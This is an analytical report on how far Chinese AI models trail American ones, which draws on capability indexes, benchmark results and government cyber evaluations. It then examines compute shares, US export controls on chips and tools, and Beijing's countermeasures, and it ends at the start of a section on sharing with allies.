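Some researchers regard the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as the most reliable single measure of AI progress, according to Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, builds the index from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows the curve

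expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores respond to capability. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. Epoch then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Only differences between models mean anything, since Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

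Every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap of between four and 14 months. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI instead measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones and found a lag of four months. The best Chinese model in the May data, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, was also the best open one, so this in practice compared China with the United States.

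The four-month lag depends on a lenient rule. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the older leader's, the lag is six months.

A simpler method is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's yearly rise. In the May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.35 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculated, so

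(159.35 − 151.60) / 14 ≈ 0.55 years, or 6.6 months

Epoch's average gap for those months was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That converts to about seven months, with a range of six to just over nine. When Epoch launched the index, a model that scored 5 points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long, as METR measures task length. By that rule, the best American models in May could handle tasks about three times as long as the best Chinese ones.

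Moonshot released a much larger model, Kimi K3, in July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used early results to calculate an unofficial index score of 155.5 for K3, compared with 160 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that 4.5-point gap equals a lag of slightly under four months. Using the release dates of the American models with the nearest scores, scaling01 put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months.

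All these figures measure how long ago American models were where Chinese ones are now. The lead on today's best capability is the time China will need to reach it, which nobody can know in advance. scaling01 estimated a score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and extended the Chinese trend, which reached that score in March 2027, 11 months after the American release. Extending the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai separately gave a gap of a little under nine months.

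### Government tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. It uses 41 flaws from the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 32.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

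The institutes also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17, though Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to see their full ability, so the American scores don't measure what an ordinary customer could do with those models.

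UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Decoder considers the July results consistent with that estimate. A model can score less than half as high and be only months behind because this skill is improving very quickly. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces April ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. If the test conditions were the same, the best American score rose 19 points in about three months.

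The estimates from autumn 2026 conflict. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch's index for hacking tasks and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. But Mediafax reported in November that in two break-ins simulated by the testing company Vals, DeepSeek's open model met 73% of the objectives and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met 81%. The gap was wider in the harder break-in, where DeepSeek's model met 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. An attacker who can tolerate failed attempts may care more about that price difference than about a six-month lag.

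### Why some measures show almost no gap

The percentage gap between two models depends mostly on whether the test is still hard, and it will shrink on any fixed test as the leaders approach full marks. For two models with index scores of 160 and 152, Epoch's formula predicts scores of 98% and 92% on a made-up easy benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.2. On a made-up hard benchmark with a difficulty of 156 and the same value of a, it predicts 69% and 31%. The lag in months is the same in both cases.

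For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years. The same problem probably explains part of the narrowing that Bloomberg Intelligence reported on 5 October 2026. On the benchmark LiveBench, the Chinese shortfall had shrunk from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

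Percentages mean even less for ratings based on which of two answers people prefer. On a leaderboard for website code, Kimi K3 had 1,679 points in July and Fable 5 had 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. That is a Chinese lead of 2.9%, but the same votes would have given 1.8% if the site had started its scale 1,000 points higher. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 57% of the time. If Stanford's 2.7% comes from ratings like these, it doesn't show how long the lead is.

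Kimi K3's results also varied greatly by subject. It beat every American model at coding websites but scored about 39% on the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert mathematics, where some American models scored close to 90%. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking or the handling of very long documents.

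Some critics of the American race to AGI say China is only two to three months behind. The Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis implies a similar lag, which scaling01 calculated as 2.9 months from trend lines and 1.2 to 1.6 months from the nearest models. More than half of the index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Chinese models do well.

The index also changes. In August GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both had 60 points and Claude Opus 5 had 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By 27 November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Kimi K3.1 Pro is presumably no worse than Kimi K3, so its lower score must come mostly from harder tests. The wider gap could still be real, since the August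 version may have been too easy to separate the leaders.

### Scores, practical ability and unreleased models

Chinese models may be weaker in practice than their scores suggest. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't prepare for. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai's scores on public indexes directly affect its share price, which gives the company a strong reason to optimize for them. In Z.ai's own run of CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.7 points, but Epoch's hacking index, which combines many tests, put it half a year behind.

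After Kimi K3's release, the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall, and more likely about six. He thought it probably did better on benchmarks than in actual use, partly because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort and the model used a lot of tokens.

Outside researchers can only test models they have access to. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. American laboratories also hold models back for safety testing or because they worry about the models' hacking abilities, and scaling01 thinks the longer testing could add about a month to the true gap. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but they seem to release them sooner after training. Most of these measurement errors make the American lead look smaller than it is.

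### Compute, and what the shares count

A commonly quoted 2025 estimate, based on where the machines are located, puts 75% of the world's AI computing power in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. The estimate in Foreign Affairs, based on which country's firms control the machines, is roughly 70% for the United States and 10% for China. The American share is therefore five to seven times the Chinese share on these estimates. Both can miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in, so the real ratio may be somewhat lower.

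Comparisons of Huawei with Nvidia vary even more, depending on whether they count chips or measure the chips' performance. Tom's Hardware gives the figures below for Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin R200. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, measured here in a low-precision format common in AI. The last column applies each ratio to the 750,000 Ascend chips that Huawei expected to make in 2026, generously assuming that all of them match the 950DT.

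| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Rubin chips equal to 750,000 Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | 2 petaflops | 35 petaflops | about 43,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2–22 TB/s | 136,000–156,000 |
| Memory size | 144 GB | 288 GB | 375,000 |

Computing speed matters most in training, while bandwidth often limits how fast a finished model can answer, so Huawei is further behind in training models than in running them. If each installed Rubin chip cost $100,000, a round number assumed for illustration, the 43,000 chips that would match Huawei's planned output in computing speed would cost $4.3 billion. That is less than 1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Even measured by bandwidth, Huawei's planned output would be worth less than 3% of that investment.

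Chinese chips have a large share of their home market partly because export controls keep out Nvidia's best chips. Huawei can therefore win much of that market while China falls further behind in compute. China's large electricity supply doesn't solve this shortage of compute. Qian argues that the limit is advanced chips and memory, and that most Chinese electricity goes to industry.

Chinese laboratories have nevertheless come close to matching leading American models with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, although it labels the second figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. The difference in compute is so large that better methods are unlikely to explain all of it.

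### How the lead erodes without more chips

*Independent discovery* probably accounts for a good part of Chinese progress. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company's shortage of compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency." Moonshot says that new designs for how information passes through Kimi K3 help it turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed the figure. Two such gains would more than offset a fivefold disadvantage in compute, but only if American laboratories made no gains.

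*Published research* helps both countries. Chinese researchers wrote 41% of the most-cited AI papers in Stanford's count, according to Caixin Global. That share measures China's strength in research, not how much Chinese laboratories learn from American papers. American companies also use Chinese models. Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its model Inkling, as Fortune reported. No one appears to have estimated by how many months publication shortens the American lead.

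*Movement of staff* still favours the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. A little over 2% left each year, and not all of them went to China. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and can offer researchers less compute for experiments. The average may understate the risk, because one senior engineer can take home what a laboratory learned from a year of failed experiments, though not what it learns after they leave. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned from the United States.

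*Theft of weights* would shrink the lead suddenly. No theft of an American frontier model seems to have been publicly confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has happened, since a competent thief would leave few traces and a victim might keep quiet. If a Chinese laboratory had stolen Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would have had the model about 11 months before scaling01's trend line predicts a Chinese equivalent. But it would have needed a lot of chips to run the model, because Mythos is reportedly very large.

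Distillation is the channel with the most evidence, but that evidence doesn't show how large its effect is. Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. scaling01 considered this a possible sign of large-scale distillation but didn't think it a good test, because catching up is easier than leading, developers can tune their models to the index, and the comparison selected the fastest Chinese laboratories. thezvi thinks Kimi K3 clearly owes something to distillation, but far from everything. He also notes that its unofficial ECI score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

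Better evidence may come from what happens when distillation gets harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such measures. Tom's Hardware expects that this could widen the gap from between three and six months to nine months, which would mean that distillation is worth three to six months to Chinese laboratories. But Washington tightened the rules on rented chips at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to those chips. The two effects will be difficult to separate, so the estimate should count as an upper limit for distillation. Distillation also can't bring the lag to zero, because a laboratory can't copy the answers of a model it has no access to.

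### The lead in late 2026 and the effect of compute

No official ECI comparison covers the newest models from both countries, but the July scores allow a rough estimate. If the American frontier kept rising by 14 points a year from Fable 5's 160 in June, it would have reached about 166.5 by late November. If Moonshot kept to its own trend of 13.8 points a year from Kimi K3's 155.5, it would have reached about 160.6, five months behind the American frontier. If the best Chinese model had not improved at all since July, it would be just over nine months behind.

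The lead is probably in the upper half of that range, since benchmarks overstate the ability of open models and American laboratories withhold some models from release. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for general capability. The lead is perhaps zero in website code and clearly longer in hard mathematics. Tom's Hardware also says the gap could reach nine months, but it relies partly on Epoch's figure of six to seven months for hacking, which it presents as a gap in general intelligence.

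Whether the lead is growing or shrinking is less clear. UK AISI found that it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models grew slightly, from an average of three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. New American models and scarcer chips have probably widened the lead since July, but the LiveBench and Vals results suggest otherwise.

A large advantage in compute does not by itself make the lead grow. Let r be the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and g the factor by which the effective compute behind the best models grows each year, counting both extra chips and better methods. If both countries learn the methods at the same time, China trails by

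L = 12 × ln r / ln g months

The table uses an illustrative growth rate for effective compute of twelvefold a year. Effective compute would grow this fast if, for example, laboratories each year used four times as much compute and got three times as much out of each unit.

| American compute per unit of Chinese compute | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 9 |
| 12 | 12 |
| 25 | 16 |
| 144 | 24 |

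The first two rows use current estimates of the compute ratio and give lags close to the observed one. If the ratio stays at 5 or 7, the lag doesn't change. To reach even the 12-month end of Anthropic's goal of 12 to 24 months, the United States would need about 12 times China's compute, and to reach 24 months it would need 144 times. Distillation and theft make the lag shorter than the formula predicts, and secret methods make it longer.

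The compute ratio could well rise, because American companies are investing so much more and Huawei's output is so small. Compute also matters more than it did when laboratories used most of it for pre-training, in which a model learns from web text that both countries can collect. They now use more of it for post-training, in which a model improves through practice and feedback. SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would use about 55% of their compute for post-training by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Chinese laboratories have less compute for post-training and a less developed industry to supply the specialised data. The lead should therefore grow somewhat over the next year if chips stay scarce in China, though a one-year lead would require a much larger compute gap than current estimates show.

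## The record of export controls on China

Export controls are Washington's main tool for increasing the American advantage in compute. Nobody can measure their effect directly, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. The first major rules came out in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT set off a worldwide boom in AI spending, and Beijing was already subsidising its own chip industry. Washington has also changed the rules almost every year since. Any trend in Chinese AI after 2022 therefore has several possible causes.

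### Chips and tools from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says the 2022 rules were meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

BIS required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, and that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on it. In October 2023 BIS replaced the limit on link speed with limits on performance density, which is computing power relative to the chip's area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly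 Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits, and in 2025 Washington required a licence for that too.

The 2022 rules stopped American companies from equipping Chinese factories that make advanced chips. This would have achieved little if those factories could have bought Dutch and Japanese machines instead. The Netherlands had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 it also restricted exports of the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), and Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. BIS added more equipment to its list that October, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese lists.

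In December 2024 BIS tightened the tool controls again and added 140 organisations to its Entity List of foreign buyers who need a licence, as *Commerce Department strengthens export controls through new interim rules* (2024) describes. Chinese companies could still design an AI chip and have a foreign chip foundry such as TSMC make it, so a month later BIS required foundries to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise.

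Announcing export controls in stages let Chinese chip makers stockpile equipment before the restrictions took effect. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that they have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as in late 2023.

### H200 sales and Beijing's refusal

Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China required a change in licensing policy. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Sellers could ship to China and Macau no more than half of what they shipped of the same product to customers in the United States, so the allowance would stop growing once American buyers moved on to newer chips.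 Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that the government collected a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing did not want many of the chips. The first deliveries came only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the American licences covered up to 100,000 chips per company and most of these had to stay outside mainland China. By November several large internet companies had received about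 10,000 each, while around 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

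The stock in Hong Kong is large by Chinese standards. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H200 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. So 600,000 H200s have a combined TPP of about 9.5 billion, and the 750,000 Ascends that Huawei expected to make in 2026 would have at most 6 billion. If the Reuters figure is right, Beijing kept out more than one and a half times the computing power that Huawei planned to add in 2026.

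This is strong evidence that Beijing wants independence from American chips even if it has to give up a lot to get it. It also means the H200 policy was not a proper test of Kessler's argument, because most of the chips did not reach the companies that might have chosen them over Huawei's.

### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them. BIS had banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but had also advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the user. An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 changes that. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the rule as closing three routes to advanced compute: renting it abroad, diverting chips through third countries, and having Chinese designs made at foreign foundries.

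American export controls cover computing power that Chinese companies rent. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The limit also counts access by foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies; customers from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes; and customers from elsewhere that train models for a Chinese company. Linked data centres that pool their work count as one. The supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, and if the data centre won't provide them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

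The table converts the limit into hardware, using National Law Review's figures.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a small amount of compute for a leading laboratory, but it is not trivial. If each of 758 H100s sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half its peak speed, together they could train Kimi K2.5 in about six months, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take five and a half years. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use rented chips under the limit for one slow training run of the size common in early 2026, but not for the many experiments that come before it. It might also rent slightly less than the limit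 from each of several unconnected data centres, but using them together for a single training run would presumably make them count as linked.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An exception covers compute used only to rank or recommend products and content, which could help a company like ByteDance. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule's preamble seems to contradict this exception by requiring such data centres to get a licence after the 90 days.

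BIS also says that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that understood the rule differently to report themselves, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS's reading of the rule may be hard to defend in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

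Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whatever the chips are for, because BIS thinks dealers there are more likely to pass chips on to China. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, except for deals in which every party has advance approval. In the first five countries, recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt as long as the supplier reports each month what it sent and to whom. Microsoft could keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waited for a licence. American companies are still subject to the 12 million limit on serving Chinese customers.

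Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Foundries now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not controlled, especially if its designer is from a country that BIS considers risky. Designers in some friendly countries, such as Israel, will also need BIS approval before a foundry can freely ship their advanced chips.

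The rule has at least two large gaps. It does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. BIS will also decide licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect abroad depends on how many it approves.

The rule also removed the export control on AI model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this control was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump's officials had declined to enforce, so little changes in practice. But the US now controls the chips that run a frontier model much more strictly than the model itself. A company that places its weights in an allied country needs permission mainly for the hardware.

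### Shortage, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies seem to be short of chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Moonshot's president has also described a shortage, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases. Companies can exaggerate a shortage to win state support or make their results look more impressive, but Tencent has little reason to invent one because it has shareholders to reassure.

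The amount of computing power Chinese companies rented abroad is uncertain. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

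The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Assuming a price of $100,000 per Rubin chip, that would be 440,000 to 620,000 chips, with at least ten times the computing speed of Huawei's planned output for 2026. The forecast may include lost sales to other customers in the five countries, so it is better treated as an upper limit on Chinese demand. But even a fifth of it would be about twice Huawei's output. If Chinese demand is at least that large, rented chips have been a bigger source of new compute for Chinese AI than Huawei, and the November rule could matter more than any control since 2022.

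The scale of smuggling is harder to estimate. The Supermicro case involves $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would hold 50,000 chips at an assumed $50,000 per chip. If those chips were H100s, they would have 13% of the total processing performance of the chips Huawei planned to make in 2026, and if they were B200s, 30%. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. These are allegations, and the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of total smuggling because better policing also raises it.

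A recent study, described in The Indian Express, found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models that suggest their makers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed China to buy. The patterns can't show whether the chips were, for example, in a rented data centre in Malaysia or a smuggled server in Hangzhou.

### What China built for itself

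Chinese manufacturers have kept increasing their output of AI chips with the tools they have. SMIC makes Huawei's processors on DUV machines, but industry insiders think only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. At that rate, SMIC needs twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese manufacturers can't make their circuits any smaller with this equipment. If he is right, they can still build more factories, but their chips will fall further behind Nvidia's.

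Chinese toolmakers are gaining customers too. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A factory that can't rely on foreign equipment has to try local tools, and the toolmaker learns from the factory's complaints.

The controls may also have encouraged China's open-weight models. Jin and colleagues studied forks, which are developers' own copies of a project, on the code-sharing website GitHub. Around major American policy events, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, while those of American projects rose by 0.012, a difference of about one fork per project every eight weeks. After 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into compressing models and running them on less hardware.

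American projects serve here as a rough control group, which most evidence on the export controls lacks. The comparison is weak, though, because Beijing was promoting open-source software before the export controls and Chinese laboratories were releasing popular models at the same time. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. If the effect is real, it works against an American monopoly, since cheap open models that need few chips can spread to countries that American companies hoped to supply.

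### Preserving the lead or speeding up self-sufficiency

The main argument for the controls is that they keep Chinese compute down during the years that matter. If effective compute behind the best models grows twelvefold a year, halving China's compute would lengthen its lag by

12 × ln 2 / ln 12 ≈ 3.3 months

This is a useful addition to a lead of six to nine months, but the resulting lead would at best just reach the low end of Anthropic's target.

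Critics answer that the controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that further restrictions would accelerate China's development of rival technology (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so. Chinese toolmakers have grown, as Dassen would predict, but one would expect the same from Beijing's continued subsidies alone, so their growth doesn't settle the question.

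Both sides could be right about different years. Suppose that without controls China would get S times as much new compute this year as it does with them, and that its yearly supply would then grow by a factor of G₀ without controls and a faster G₁ with them. The controls stop reducing China's yearly supply after

t = ln S / ln (G₁/G₀) years

The table uses made-up numbers, with S = 6 and growth of 30% a year without controls.

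| Growth in supply with controls | Years until China's yearly supply is higher because of them |
|---|---|
| 40% a year | 24 |
| 60% a year | 8.6 |
| 100% a year | 4.2 |

This dispute is partly about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 could accept even the last row and still want controls, but someone who expects the rivalry to last decades should worry about the second row. The dispute is also partly about EUV machines, because if China can't make smaller circuits without them, controls may never make its supply grow faster.

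Better data would narrow the disagreement, and some of it should exist by late 2027:

- Chinese suppliers' share of sales for each kind of tool. If the share has risen much faster for tools that China can't freely import than for those it can, the controls are probably a cause.
- The total performance of the chips China makes, rather than their share of the Chinese market.
- What Chinese companies buy when they can freely choose between American and Chinese chips. The H200 sales might have shown this if Beijing had let them go ahead.
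- The Chinese lag before and after 17 February 2027, together with the amount of rented compute that Chinese companies lost. Stronger defences against distillation will blur this comparison.

### Pressure on allied toolmakers

Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the remaining gap between American and allied tool controls. The bill would first give the administration 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, to negotiate with allies. If diplomacy fails and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign equipment itself. The bill covers immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV machine, as well as repairs and software updates for machines already in designated Chinese factories.

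The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes, and Hindustan Times expected Congress to decide within weeks.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November that the Netherlands is trying to stop the US chip export control bill. The Dutch trade minister complained that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, told reporters that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination. CoCom's members argued over the same issue in the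 1980s.

The restriction on repairs would probably hurt Chinese chip makers fastest. They already have hundreds of DUV machines, so a ban on new sales would mostly limit their growth, while a lack of repairs would reduce what they make now as machines wear out. But a pseudonymous lithography expert quoted by Hindustan Times thinks the machines would then pass to a Chinese lithography company, Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them. The bill would also stop China from expanding its production of the older chips used in cars and household electronics. China makes about two-thirds of these chips in one common size.

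Allied governments can currently decide how far to follow American export controls. The bill might bring stricter controls sooner, but the United States would be using its own law against the countries whose factories it depends on.

### Beijing's countermeasures

China's most effective response so far has been to restrict minerals. On 9 October 2025, just after Washington extended its restrictions on listed Chinese companies to the affiliates they own, China announced controls on rare earths that would have applied worldwide. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Within weeks the two governments made a deal, which Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025) describes. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended the new rare-earth controls and agreed to issue general licences for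 rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

Beijing got an American export control suspended by threatening the supply of minerals that American industry could not quickly replace. This makes it harder to treat the controls as a permanent part of any American lead. Washington may have to choose between tighter chip controls and a steady supply of minerals, because Beijing can respond to tighter controls by cutting that supply.

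China can put pressure on foreign companies too. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese decrees penalise firms for obeying foreign sanctions, so China could punish ASML for following an American law that the Dutch government opposes.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule but named no specific one, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). New limits on mineral exports would be the obvious choice, though they would endanger the trade truce. They could also push US allies towards Washington, since Dutch, Japanese and South Korean factories need Chinese minerals too and would then have a reason to find other suppliers together.

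## Sharing with allies: arrangements in force and proposals

The United States wants its allies to keep chips and chipmaking machines away from China, but it has changed its policy several times on what they should get in return. No arrangement in force in December 2026 gives an ally rights in a frontier AI system. Most of the arrangements are for selling American technology abroad, and foreigners can use the most restricted American models only while the Commerce Department permits it.

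### The AI Diffusion Rule

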